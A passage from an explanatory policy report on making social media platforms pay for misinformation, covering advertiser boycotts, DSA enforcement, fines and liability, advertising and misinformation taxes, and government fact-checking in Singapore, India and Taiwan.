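If advertisers refused to appear near falsehoods, platforms would have a financial reason to remove them. But advertisers often don't know that their advertisements appear near misinformation, as Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues note, citing a 2024 article in Nature by Ahmad and colleagues. Ahmad and colleagues found that many companies advertised on websites that publish misinformation, through automated systems that choose where advertisements appear, and that most of the managers surveyed didn't know their own company did so. Some consumers switched to other companies when they learned that a company advertised on these websites.

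This suggests that better information would put more pressure on people who publish falsehoods. However, an advertiser may react less to misinformation on Facebook than to the same falsehood on a website. A company can look up a website that carries its advertisements and block it. On a social media feed, each user sees the advertisement between different posts, so neither the company nor its customers can easily check what was next to it.

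### The boycotts of Facebook and Twitter

In July 2020, more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook in a campaign called Stop Hate for Profit, which was mainly about hate speech, although the organisers also complained about misinformation. Facebook announced some stricter rules as companies were joining, including a wider ban on hateful advertisements. Its revenue that quarter was still 22% higher than a year earlier. The pandemic had pushed shopping online, so revenue might have grown faster without the boycott, but the damage was evidently small.

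Facebook has millions of advertisers, and its 100 largest supplied only 16% of its revenue at the time, which limits the effect of a boycott by large brands. Its auction also reduces the effect, because smaller businesses can buy the ad slots that those brands give up.

Twitter relied much more on large brands. After Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, many advertisers worried about what would appear beside their ads. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report that the average price of a thousand impressions fell 61%, from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 in 2024. They consider the fall small by historical standards and suggest that advertisers may not respond strongly to toxic content.

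But a 61% fall in price is large compared with what Twitter might lose by hiding toxic posts. In their experiment, hiding these posts reduced advertisement impressions on Twitter by about 6%, though that estimate was uncertain. If the number of impressions stayed the same, one year at the lower price would lose Twitter about as much revenue as ten years with 6% fewer impressions. A platform that expected to lose so many advertisers would have a strong reason to moderate.

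None of these figures isolates advertisers' reaction to misinformation. It isn't even clear how much of the fall was a reaction to content, since Musk also dismissed much of the staff and changed how the platform verified accounts. The recovery in price doesn't prove that revenue recovered, because X could have been selling fewer impressions at a higher price. The episode suggests that advertisers can punish a platform that depends on a few large brands, though the punishment may not last.

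### Legal action over boycotts

Joint action by advertisers has since become legally risky in the United States. In August 2024, X sued the World Federation of Advertisers and several of its members, alleging that they had conspired to withhold advertising. The case concerned the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, an initiative that set common standards for the content brands should avoid. The federation closed the initiative within days, before any court had ruled on the allegations, saying that they had drained its resources.

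The FTC has applied similar pressure. In June 2025 it allowed two large advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, to merge on the condition that they wouldn't coordinate with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of the publishers' politics. It then acted against the largest agencies in April 2026.

Competition law generally lets a company choose where it advertises, but it can forbid companies from agreeing to withhold their business together. Supporters of the FTC's approach argue that a few advertising agencies handle so much spending that a shared blacklist could ruin a publisher for holding unpopular but lawful views. Opponents respond that companies have a right not to fund material they object to, and that shared standards save each of them from investigating every platform alone. Both arguments have some force, because companies could use the same system to avoid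 funding fake cancer cures or to avoid funding one side of politics.

The FTC also investigated Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that had reported that major brands' ads appeared beside pro-Nazi posts on X. In August 2025, a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction against the investigation, finding that "retaliatory animus" had motivated it, according to Techdirt's *Federal Judge Delivers Judicial Smackdown To FTC’s Politically Motivated Attack* (2025). Such investigations may matter more than the cases against agencies, because advertisers who don't know what their money supports depend on outsiders to find out. A watchdog that fears years of legal costs may publish less, even if it expects to win.

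Companies can still avoid a platform on their own. When X was preparing its new payment scheme in August 2026, media buyers and creators' agents told Mercante that X's controversial feed made the platform less valuable to advertisers and creators than its competitors. Most of the five people she interviewed said they hadn't been thinking much about X. Large brands can pay someone to monitor where their ads appear, but this is seldom worthwhile for a small business. If legal risk stops companies from sharing what they learn, a platform funded mainly by small businesses faces little pressure from advertisers over misinformation.

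## Making platforms pay: duties, fines, liability and taxes

Users often don't realise that a post has misled them, and advertisers seldom know what appeared next to their ads. If neither group makes misinformation expensive for a platform, governments can try to do so by law. They can require platforms to reduce the risks they create, charge them for supervision, let victims sue them, or tax them.

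### Arguments for charging platforms, and the replies

Kazemi and Mihalcea compare misinformation to pollution. A company is responsible for the damage when its factory leaks, whether a careless employee or poor management caused the leak, and they think platforms should be responsible for misinformation in the same way. In this analogy, the man who posted the video about his herbal tea is a polluter too. American courts ordered the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones to pay $1.49 billion for lies about the Sandy Hook school massacre, but few people who post falsehoods have that much money, and many are hard to find.

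In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi offered a different principle: the law should generally put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, who may not be the person most to blame. Suppose it takes a viewer a dollar's worth of time to check the tea video, while the platform can research it properly for $15. One check by the platform costs far less than separate checks by 100,000 viewers, but more than checks by ten. *Disinformation, Stochastic Harm, and Costly Effort* (Khan and Wright, 2022) also considers platforms best placed to prevent harm, because only they have full access to their data as people post. The principle therefore supports charging platforms mainly for posts that many people see, though somebody else could carry out the checks they pay for.

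Opponents reply that platforms will pass the cost on. Google, for example, adds a 2% fee for advertisements shown in Britain, which has a 2% tax on digital services. But advertisers can respond by bidding less. Suppose a shop wins an auction against a restaurant willing to pay $12. With a 2% fee, the restaurant will bid only about $11.76. The shop pays the restaurant's bid plus the fee, which comes to $12, the same as before, so the platform bears the whole cost. Real auctions are more complicated, and a platform might show users more advertisements to recover the money. Even so, a charge can reduce misinformation if the platform pays less when it carries less of it.

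Regulation may hurt small platforms more than large ones. Complying with a complicated law might cost $5 million a year, which would be 10% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 million but only 0.0025% for Meta. Lawmakers can exempt small platforms, though people who post falsehoods may then move to them. Kazemi and Mihalcea accept that their proposed tax could weaken platforms against foreign competitors and hurt small businesses that use them, but consider this less important than protecting the public.

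Penalties can also lead a platform to remove too many accurate posts. In the earlier example, the best threshold for removing the tea video was 56%, counting the harm to outsiders from both missed falsehoods and wrongful removals. If the law makes the company pay for the first kind of harm but not the second, the company will lower its threshold to 20% and take down many videos that would be better left up, including some by oncologists. The law therefore also has to discourage wrongful removals, for instance by giving users a right of appeal.

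### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) does give users that right, but it doesn't make misinformation illegal. A video claiming that tea cures cancer may be lawful, and the DSA doesn't order platforms to remove it. The law instead requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to examine how their services might cause harm on a large scale.

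Platforms assess their risks at least once a year. *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* (Isola, 2026) lists the four kinds they must consider: illegal content, damage to people's basic rights, threats to elections and public safety, and harm to health, children or well-being. False claims about voting fall under the third kind and health misinformation under the fourth. A platform must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it finds. If TikTok found that its ranking was showing false cancer cures to millions of people, it might change the ranking, hire more moderators or stop paying the people who post such videos.

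An independent auditor checks the platform's compliance every year. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor some reason not to be too critical. The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, can also demand information and open an investigation. If it suspects a breach, it publishes preliminary findings, and the company can reply or offer binding commitments to change. The Commission can then accept the commitments, or it can decide that the company broke the law and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

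The Code of Conduct on Disinformation adds more specific promises. It began outside the DSA and became part of the DSA system on 1 July 2025. Companies that sign it choose commitments, such as cutting off advertising revenue for disinformation, acting against fake accounts, working with fact-checkers and giving researchers data. The annual audit covers these commitments, and keeping them can help a platform show that it is reducing its risks. But no platform has to sign. Twitter left the earlier version in 2023, and Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would not commit to adding fact-checks to search results or YouTube videos.

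It is too early to tell whether making the Code part of the DSA has helped. The share of misinformation in Science Feedback's TikTok sample had risen by October 2025, but that was only three months after the change, and nobody knows what the share would have been without it.

### The cases so far

*Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026) review most of the Commission's recent cases. The second was written for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (MediaPost, 2026) and *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (Euronews, 2026) cover two later steps.

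| Company | Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| X | Misleading "blue check" badges, advertising records, researchers' access to data | €120 million fine in December 2025; plan to comply approved in July 2026 |
| Temu, an online marketplace | Poor assessment of the risk from illegal products | €200 million fine |
| TikTok | Advertising records | Binding commitments, no fine |
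| TikTok | Addictive design, children's privacy, its feed's "rabbit hole effect" | Preliminary findings |
| Meta | Tools for reporting illegal content and appealing against removals | Binding commitments, no fine |
| Meta | Researchers' access to data, children under 13, addictive design, scam advertisements | Preliminary findings |

None of these findings penalises a platform for carrying ordinary users' false posts. Some would still help outside researchers, who can't measure misinformation without data. The Commission has also opened investigations that deal more directly with misinformation. One, opened in December 2023, covers how well X counters manipulation of information, including with Community Notes. X's 2025 fine didn't settle that part of the investigation. Another, opened in December 2024 after Romania annulled a presidential vote, concerns how TikTok dealt with risks to elections.

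The cases suggest that a platform can't satisfy the Commission just by completing the paperwork. Temu had relied on general information about online shopping and hadn't examined whether its own recommendations promoted illegal products. Isola reports that TikTok's assessments followed recognised international standards, but the Commission still found the company's treatment of addictive design inadequate. It thought optional tools such as screen-time prompts were too weak when the risk came from the design of the feed itself. By the same reasoning, a label that users can ignore might be too weak if a platform's ranking keeps recommending false cancer cures.

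In its settlement of 30 November 2026, Meta agreed to reduce the number of clicks needed to report illegal content on Facebook or Instagram to two within four months. The Commission had counted between 11 and 20. Anyone can check whether Meta has met so specific a duty. A duty to reduce the risk from misinformation is much harder to check, because the risk depends on what people believe and do after they close the app.

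X argued that the finding about its badges interfered with its freedom to run a business, which EU law protects. The Commission replied that it could limit this freedom if the restriction was lawful, necessary and proportionate. Courts may have to weigh the same arguments if the Commission orders a platform to give up engagement in order to reduce misinformation.

Stricter rules in one region could also make other regions worse off. Chakravorti (2022), in *The Misinformation Paradox*, argues that platforms have limited budgets for moderation, so they will move staff to where regulators demand most. He cites testimony by the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen that 87% of Facebook's spending on identifying misinformation went to the United States, although about 90% of its users lived elsewhere. But the United States had fewer rules than Europe, so regulation can't explain that imbalance.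 It fits Chakravorti's other explanation better, which is that Facebook earned $50.25 per user in the United States and Canada and only $9.82 worldwide. New duties in Europe might also lead platforms to increase their total moderation budgets, or to fund software that works equally well in other regions.

### Britain's narrower law

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, more than the DSA does, but covers much less misinformation. Its main duties concern illegal content and material harmful to children. The government had also proposed duties covering lawful content harmful to adults, which could have included health misinformation, but dropped them in 2022 after critics warned that platforms would censor lawful speech.

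The Act did make it an offence to send a message that the sender knows to be false, intending to cause more than trivial psychological or physical harm. This covers very few false posts. The man selling the tea knows his claim is false, but he wants money and may not intend to hurt anyone. He may be committing fraud, which is among the crimes platforms must try to prevent. The woman who believes him and shares his video is committing neither offence, although her post could persuade just as many patients to put off surgery. The Act also covers some disinformation from foreign states.

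In 2025 a House of Commons committee concluded that the Act, even fully in force, would have made little difference to the false claims that spread before the riots of summer 2024. But the narrower law also gives a British regulator less opportunity to press platforms to remove lawful opinions that the government dislikes, because it mostly covers illegal posts.

### Making platforms fund their regulator

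The DSA makes the largest platforms pay for their own supervision. The Commission estimates its costs for the year and divides them among the companies according to how many people in the EU use each service. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide profit. Meta's profit in 2024 was about $62.4 billion, so a fee based on that year would be capped at about $31 million. Meta now earns that much from advertising in a little over an hour.

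Meta and TikTok challenged the fees, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set their fees for 2023. The court ruled that the Commission's method of counting users was an essential part of the calculation, so the Commission should have adopted it through a delegated act, a type of regulation that the European Parliament and member states can block. The court didn't reject the idea of charging platforms, and it kept the fees in place for up to 12 months while the Commission corrected the procedure.

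Meta also objected that a company reporting a loss pays nothing, however many users it has and however much work it causes the regulator. The objection is reasonable, because a platform could spend heavily to gain users, make a loss and leave its profitable competitors to fund its supervision.

The fee platforms pay to fund the regulator doesn't fall when they carry less misinformation, so it gives them no direct incentive to reduce it. But it spares taxpayers the expense, and a platform can't stop paying because it dislikes an investigation. Platforms' auditors lack that protection, since a company can hire someone else when the contract ends.

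### How likely must a fine be?

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

probability of the fine × size of the fine ≥ gain from breaking the rule

A maximum fine of 6% of Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion would be about $9.9 billion. An internal document estimated that Meta earned roughly $7 billion a year from the scam advertisements with the clearest signs of fraud. If breaking a rule brings in that much, the company must expect at least a 71% chance (7 ÷ 9.9) of the maximum fine every year for the expected fine to cancel out the revenue. With Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states*), the maximum rises to about $12.1 billion and the necessary chance falls to 58%.

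But the $7 billion is revenue, and a company loses less than that by obeying the rule. It can sell many of the slots to other advertisers. EU law also can't make Meta change what it shows in Brazil, so the company only has to compare the fine with what it gains in the EU. On the other hand, a company may keep breaking a rule for years before the Commission fines it. The Commission opened its investigation into Meta in April 2024 and published its preliminary findings on scam advertisements more than two and a half years later. These differences matter a great deal:

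| Gain the company would give up | Chance of the maximum $9.9 billion fine needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| $7 billion a year, fine possible every year | 71% |
| $2 billion a year after selling the slots to others | 20% |
| $1.4 billion a year, if a fifth of the $7 billion comes from the EU | 14% |
| The same $1.4 billion a year, but one fine after three years | 43% |
| $7 billion a year, but one fine after three years | Impossible, since the gain is $21 billion |

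(The $2 billion and the one-fifth are invented.) The Commission can also charge a company that ignores its decision up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. For Meta, that would be about $27.5 million a day. The charge makes it expensive to keep breaking the rule after the decision, but it doesn't recover what the company earned from breaking it before then.

A company will also expect a fine below the maximum. Even if it were certain to pay €200 million, as Temu was fined, it would have no financial reason to give up $1.4 billion. Nobody knows how much platforms gain from ordinary misinformation. The gain may be much smaller than from scam advertisements, in which case a modest fine might be enough to deter it.

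### Regulating effort that nobody can see

The calculation above assumes that a regulator can tell when a company has broken a rule. That is harder with misinformation, because the harm depends partly on luck and may not show how careful the platform was. Someone might read a false rumour and attack a pizzeria, or millions might read it and do nothing. Khan and Wright model this as a principal-agent problem, in which the regulator wants the platform to make an effort that the regulator can't fully observe. They use "disinformation" broadly, for toxic as well as deliberately false content.

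In their model, more effort makes serious harm less likely, but each extra unit of effort costs more and achieves no more than the last. The best level minimises the total of two costs:

chance of harm × damage + cost of the platform's effort

Suppose a harmful event does $2 billion of damage and the platform has four choices (all the numbers in this example are invented):

| Effort | Yearly cost | Chance of harm | Expected damage | Total cost |
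|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 50% | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| Low | $100 million | 30% | $600 million | $700 million |
| Medium | $250 million | 20% | $400 million | $650 million |
| High | $450 million | 15% | $300 million | $750 million |

Medium effort is best for society as a whole, but a platform that pays for none of the damage will choose no effort. Strict liability would solve this by making the platform pay the full $2 billion whenever harm occurs, however careful it has been. Its costs would then match the last column, and it would choose medium effort without the regulator having to monitor it.

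Khan and Wright doubt that this would work for disinformation, because people commit the harmful acts themselves and it is hard to show which posts influenced them. If a court can connect only one event in five to the platform, an event costs the platform $400 million on average. The platform would expect to pay $200 million with no effort and $220 million with low effort, so it would again do nothing. The penalty would have to be $10 billion to restore the incentive.

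A regulator can instead set a required level of effort and audit the platform to check that it complies. Lawyers call this a negligence standard. If the required effort is low, the platform will do that much and no more. Increasing the fine makes no difference, since a platform that passes its audits never pays it. The standard also tends to become too lax over time, because people who spread disinformation learn to get round fixed rules. For example, if platforms must catch posts saying that a tea "cures cancer", sellers will switch to phrases like "what your oncologist won't tell you".

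The regulator could require medium effort if it knew that medium effort was best, but it may not know this. If medium effort cost $400 million instead of $250 million, the total would be $800 million and low effort would be better. Only the platform knows what medium effort costs it, including lost advertising. Khan and Wright prove that no standard based only on the chance of harm and the damage it would do can always produce the best effort.

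They also consider a standard that rises after a harmful event and then gradually weakens. Moving from low to medium effort costs the platform an extra $150 million a year and makes an event 10 percentage points less likely, so it is worthwhile for the platform only if an event costs it at least $1.5 billion. If the regulator responds to an event by requiring medium effort, a platform already making that effort loses nothing, so the threat gives it no reason to continue. The regulator has to threaten to require more than the best level, which is medium in this example. High effort costs $200 million a year more than medium, so the threat alone would reach $1.5 billion only if the platform expected the higher requirement to last about seven and a half years, ignoring interest and any further events.

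Khan and Wright call this result counterintuitive and don't recommend excessive moderation as a policy. They also leave out the harm to people whose accurate posts the platform removes. If greater moderation effort silences more oncologists, the best level of effort is lower than in their model, and the threatened overreaction does more damage.

The DSA resembles a negligence standard, but platforms have to reassess their risks every year, and the Commission can object when their precautions go out of date. This should help keep the rules from becoming too lax. However, the Commission doesn't learn from this process how much engagement platforms lose by taking precautions, so making them report the results of their own experiments could improve enforcement more than raising the maximum fine.

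### Why Americans can rarely sue over a false post

In the United States, under Section 230 of a 1996 law, an online service isn't legally the publisher or speaker of what its users post. The law also protects services that remove material in good faith. Platforms therefore avoid most legal costs whether they leave a post up or remove it. The woman who delayed surgery generally can't sue the platform for showing her the tea video, and the oncologist can't easily sue it for removing her warning.

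People who want to hold platforms liable have increasingly sued over product design. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury returned a $375 million verdict against Meta in a child safety case. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, objects that calling something product design can be a way around Section 230 and the constitutional protection of speech. In May, Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap settled the first federal test case brought by a school district, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group.

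In August, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let about 2,400 lawsuits over addictive design continue (Stanciuc, 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*). It ruled that Meta couldn't appeal at that stage, because Section 230 can protect a company from liability but not from having to defend a lawsuit (Law360, *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope (2026) argues that the ruling will hurt small services as well as large ones (*Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*). A small forum may be unable to afford years of litigation even if it would eventually win.

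### Meta's settlement with the states

Meta agreed to settle with nearly every state eight days after the trial of four states' claims began. The states had accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to make young people use them compulsively and of misleading the public about the risks. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*).

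News reports give different totals for Meta's settlement because there are two agreements. The main one is worth up to $17.1 billion, and a separate agreement with Texas brings the total to about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Meta will pay about $12.7 billion over ten years whatever its competitors do. It will pay the other $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok introduce similar protections and together pay the same amount. On 26 August, the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) described the settlement as subject to court approval. Two days later, China Daily's *Meta to pay $18b to settle states' teen safety lawsuit* (2026) reported that a federal judge had approved the main agreement.

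The $12.7 billion comes to $1.27 billion a year, or about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Meta's share price rose by about 1% on the day. Investors may have thought the payment was small, or been relieved that the trial was over, since the four states were demanding $1.4 trillion. The changes to the apps could cost more than the payment. Unless a parent agrees otherwise, people under 18 will have a two-hour daily limit and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. An independent auditor will check compliance. New Mexico's attorney general told Fortune (2026) that his state had already won stronger protections on its own.

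If YouTube and TikTok join, the daily limit will fall to one hour. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) explains that teenagers who face a restriction on one app move to another. Meta has an interest in saying so, but the experiment that hid toxic posts found a similar shift to other platforms among adults. Platforms could be readier to accept rules on misinformation if those rules also tightened only when competitors joined.

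The settlement is about features that keep teenagers on an app, such as visible like counts, so it isn't an example of Meta paying for spreading misinformation.

### Could the same arguments reach misinformation?

A lawsuit over recommending the tea video is hard to separate from a lawsuit over speech, because the video harms a patient through its content. An endless feed, by contrast, can keep a teenager awake whatever it shows. Even in the states' case, the federal trial court had held that Section 230 protected most of the design features the states complained about, according to the order on FindLaw.

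Abolishing Section 230 would also do less than many people expect, because American law protects most false speech. In 1991, the Ninth Circuit held that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia had no duty to check its accuracy, even though two people had become critically ill after relying on it to choose mushrooms to eat. If a book publisher with editors didn't have that duty, a platform hosting a stranger's video may not have it either. Without Section 230, platforms would face more defamation claims, which could reduce lies about identifiable people but would do little about false claims about cancer cures.

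The First Amendment also limits the duties governments can impose. In 2022, California required large platforms to report how they moderate content, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation. X sued, an appeals court blocked the part requiring companies to report on categories such as disinformation, and California agreed in 2025 not to enforce it. Lawfare argues that Meta's settlement lets states achieve what the Constitution would stop them from ordering. For example, a court had blocked a California rule hiding like counts from minors. A company can give up a right when it settles a case, but a government could misuse this by threatening enormous damages until platforms agree to remove speech it dislikes.

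The states' claims that Meta had deceived the public fared better in court because they concerned what the company itself had said. A platform that promises to remove false medical claims and knowingly leaves them up could face a similar lawsuit, but it could protect itself by promising less. The FTC's inquiry into whether YouTube broke its own terms gives platforms the same reason to promise less.

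In *If we want a better information ecosystem, focus on who controls it*, Melford (2026) wants governments to give platforms legal responsibilities for their algorithms like those of publishers. She represents the Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites for their risk of disinformation. She compares platforms to a water company, which should clean the supply so that households don't have to boil it. She also proposes audits and a choice of ranking, which seem more promising than a publisher's liability because American publishers have little liability for being wrong, as the mushroom case shows.

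### Repaying victims of fraud

Liability works better for fraud, because a victim can usually show how much she lost and when. Since October 2024, banks in Britain have had to reimburse many victims of payment scams, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, and the platform where the victim found the scam pays nothing. By Calabresi's principle, exempting the platform may be a mistake, since it could have stopped the advertisement before thousands of people saw it, while the bank sees only one suspicious payment at a time.

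EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 on payment rules that would move some of this cost to platforms. A bank that has reimbursed a customer could recover the money from a platform that knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. For example, if someone reports a fake investment advertisement on Monday, the platform leaves it up, and a man loses €5,000 to it on Thursday, the bank that repays him could recover the €5,000 from the platform.

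This gives a platform a reason to deal with reports quickly, but less reason to look for fraud that nobody has reported. It might even prefer not to know, if a warning from its own software could count as knowledge. Making the platform pay for every proven loss would avoid this problem, but it would also pay for scams that no reasonable check could have caught.

Neither version would help the woman with the tumour. She would have to show that she had seen the tea video, that it was why she put off surgery and that the delay made her illness worse, none of which would appear on a bank statement.

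### Taxing advertising

Governments can tax digital advertising without proving any particular harm. The economist Paul Romer proposed taxing revenue from targeted advertising to encourage companies to make money in other ways, such as subscriptions. Kazemi and Mihalcea recount that when critics said companies would avoid the tax by changing how they make money, Romer replied that this would still be a success.

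Two other economists, Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, have proposed a 50% tax on digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year. Meta would have owed about $80 billion on its 2024 revenue, more than its operating profit of $69 billion. The tax is meant to change how platforms make money, and a company that kept the same business model would struggle to survive it. The exemption for the first $500 million would help smaller competitors.

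A smaller tax on all advertising revenue might do nothing about misinformation, or even make it worse. In the threshold example, the company would gain 4 cents in revenue by leaving the tea video up, and lose 6 cents if it was false. Suppose all of these amounts, and the 15-cent cost of a wrongful removal, come from present or future advertising. A 50% tax halves them all, but the company still has to pay the full 1 cent that it costs to act. Its threshold is then

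(2 + 1 + 7.5) ÷ (3 + 7.5) = 100%

Before the tax, the company removed videos that were at least 95% likely to be false, but now it has no financial reason to remove any. The tax reduces the profit from misleading users and the value of keeping their trust by the same proportion, while detection costs as much as before. Letting companies deduct what they spend on detection would correct this, but it would also give them a reason to label as much of their spending as possible "detection".

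Replacing advertising with subscriptions could have a larger effect. In Liu and colleagues' model, subscription platforms moderate more strictly, perhaps too strictly. People who can't afford a subscription would also lose access.

### Taxing misinformation itself

Kazemi and Mihalcea propose taxing platforms on the misinformation they carry. A Pigouvian tax sets the charge equal to the harm a company does to outsiders, so that the company takes that harm into account. Since nobody knows how much harm one more false post does, Kazemi and Mihalcea suggest choosing a target for reducing misinformation and adjusting the tax until platforms meet it. Governments can do the same with carbon emissions when they can't calculate the ideal tax rate.

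To make counting easier, they would tax only viral misinformation, false claims whose engagement exceeds a certain level. Fact-checkers would identify the claims and platforms would supply the engagement figures. This follows the logic of checking a video once if 100,000 people watch it. But a platform could limit a false post's spread just before it reached the taxable level. A seller could also post 50 versions of the tea video, each with too little engagement to be taxed. The regulator would have to add up the engagement for all versions of a claim, which requires the matching software that platforms use to find repeated claims.

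The figures are also uncertain. If a tax based on Science Feedback's central estimate for Facebook came to $1 billion, the margin of error would put the bill anywhere from about $890 million to $1.13 billion. A bigger sample would narrow that range but wouldn't settle what to count. Including abusive and borderline posts nearly tripled the figure for X. Because the definition could change the tax so much, platforms would have a strong reason to lobby over it, and governments would be tempted to include criticism of themselves.

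Platforms might also try to appear to carry less misinformation than they do. If inspectors always used the same search terms, a company could remove false claims from those results and leave the rest, as Meta did with scam advertisements in Japan. A random sample of everything users see would be harder to manipulate, but the company holds the data needed to draw it. The company could also make fact-checkers' work harder, since a false claim that nobody has checked wouldn't be taxable.

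Khan and Wright suggest a cruder alternative, in which a platform reports what moderation costs it and the regulator bases the tax on that report. Because most of that cost is lost engagement, this would tax engagement in general, including with cooking videos. The platform would also have a reason to misreport the cost. Kazemi and Mihalcea summarise a proposal by Van Alstyne to penalise the individuals who create false posts. This would target the tea seller, but it would not change a ranking system that shows his video to a million people.

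## Governments as funders and operators of detection

Fines and taxes leave detection to the platforms. A government could also do some of that work itself or pay someone else to do it.

### Public money and the conflict of interest

Suppose it costs $15 to research the video about the herbal tea, and the answer is worth 10 cents to each of 1,000 people. Together they would gain $100, but none of them would pay $15 alone, and each can wait for somebody else to pay and then read the answer free. Economists call such an answer a public good, because one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and it is hard to exclude people who haven't paid. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods, which is the usual argument for funding them through taxes. A state also has no advertising revenue from the video to protect.

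How much a state should spend on detection depends on how much harm misinformation does. At a French parliamentary hearing in April 2026, Sylvie Josserand, a National Rally deputy, quoted a government report that put false information at 0.16% of the time French people spend on media (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 58*, 2026). This is an average, and even two minutes spent on a false cancer cure can do great harm. Still, the low figure is a reason not to assume that the benefits of detection are large.

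The main objection is that a government is often a party to the dispute it would judge. Suppose a post reveals that a minister gave a contract to his brother. If removing the post would cost him $1 and spare him embarrassment worth $5, he gains $4 by removing it, whether or not it is true. A better detector wouldn't help, because he has no reason to look at its score. He has nothing at stake in the tea video, unless his own department approved the tea. The objection is therefore very strong for claims that affect officials' interests and weak for others.

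### Singapore's correction orders

Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act, or POFMA, lets any minister order a correction if the minister decides that a statement of fact is false and that acting is in the public interest. A government office issues the order. The person who posted the statement must add a notice saying that it is false or linking to the government's account of the facts, but the post can stay up. A minister can also order a platform to show the correction to everyone who saw the post, and ignoring either order is a crime.

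The POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026) lists 92 cases since the law took effect in October 2019, or about 14 a year. These cases led to 146 correction orders to people or organisations and 39 to platforms. Ministers have never used their powers to order anyone to stop communicating a falsehood or any platform to disable access to a post, though they have had internet providers block whole sites five times. Ministers therefore use POFMA to answer selected claims, and it can't replace software that scans millions of posts.

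Some of those claims are about the government itself. In June 2024, the Ministry of Home Affairs ordered an opposition party to correct posts about three women accused of organising a procession to the president's official residence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued MHA correction direction and targeted correction direction in investigation into SDP*. The posts may well have been false, but the ministry oversees the police and was ruling on statements about a police matter.

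Ministers have also ordered 24 corrections from The Online Citizen, a news site critical of the government, and its affiliated pages. The government has twice put the site on a list of repeat offenders, so it must warn its readers and can't earn money from its pages. In March 2026 it also had to publish a correction in a national newspaper. Somebody who disputes an order must first ask the minister to withdraw it and can then go to court. In this kind of appeal, the court can decide whether the statement was false, but not whether the order was in the public interest. The Online Citizen and its affiliates challenged three orders in court and lost each time, according to the digital ministry, MDDI (2026). This suggests that those three orders were legally sound, but not that ministers apply the law evenly to their supporters and critics.

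Evidence of the law's effect comes mainly from an opinion survey. For RSIS's *How Effective is POFMA in Battling Online Falsehoods?* (2024), researchers at a Singapore university surveyed about 1,000 people, more than half of whom thought the law prevented falsehoods from spreading. In each of ten examples, over 80% believed the correction rather than the original post. The survey didn't measure whether people shared fewer falsehoods. Trust in the corrections is also useful only when they are accurate, since people who believe nearly all of them would also believe a mistaken one.

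### India's fact-check unit

In 2023, India's central government gave itself the power to create a unit to flag "fake, false or misleading" information about its own business. Platforms would have had to take flagged posts down or, according to Editorji's *Supreme Court puts Centre's Fact Check Unit on hold*, attach a disclaimer. A platform that refused could have lost its protection from liability for users' posts, as Indian Masterminds explains. Few platforms would have taken that risk to leave up an accurate post about a ministry, which earns them a few cents at most.

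The unit would have worked only on content where the government's conflict of interest is greatest, so it could have flagged an article about a minister's contracts but not the tea video.

The Indian government's fact-checking unit had almost no chance to flag anything. The government announced it on 20 March 2024, and the Supreme Court suspended it the next day while the Bombay High Court considered a challenge from the comedian Kunal Kamra and the Editors Guild of India. Two High Court judges had already split over the rule behind the unit. One called it censorship, and the other thought it would not have a "chilling effect" on speech, according to NE Herald's *Bombay HC strikes down Centre's bid to establish fact-checking unit*. In September a third judge sided against the government, partly because the rule didn't define "fake, false and misleading" (quoted in Lagatar24), and the court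 struck the rule down.

The government appealed. In March 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but refused to suspend the ruling in the meantime, as Informist Media's *SC refuses stay on HC fact check unit order* reports. The chief justice sympathized with the government's concern, calling some of the posts in question dangerous and saying that "clear demarcated guidelines are needed", according to The Bridge Chronicle's *SC Issues Notice to Kunal Kamra, Editors Guild*. Clearer definitions would answer the complaint about vagueness, but officials would still be judging claims about themselves.

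### Taiwan's advertising scanner

Taiwan's digital ministry looks for online fraud, which is illegal regardless of who is in power. Since December 2023, its software has scanned online advertisements for likely scams, such as fake investments and impersonations of well-known people. Anyone can also use a government website to report a suspicious advertisement or message, which the agency responsible for that subject then reviews. The ministry tells the platform to remove what the agency has confirmed as fraudulent, and the platform risks a fine if it takes more than 24 hours.

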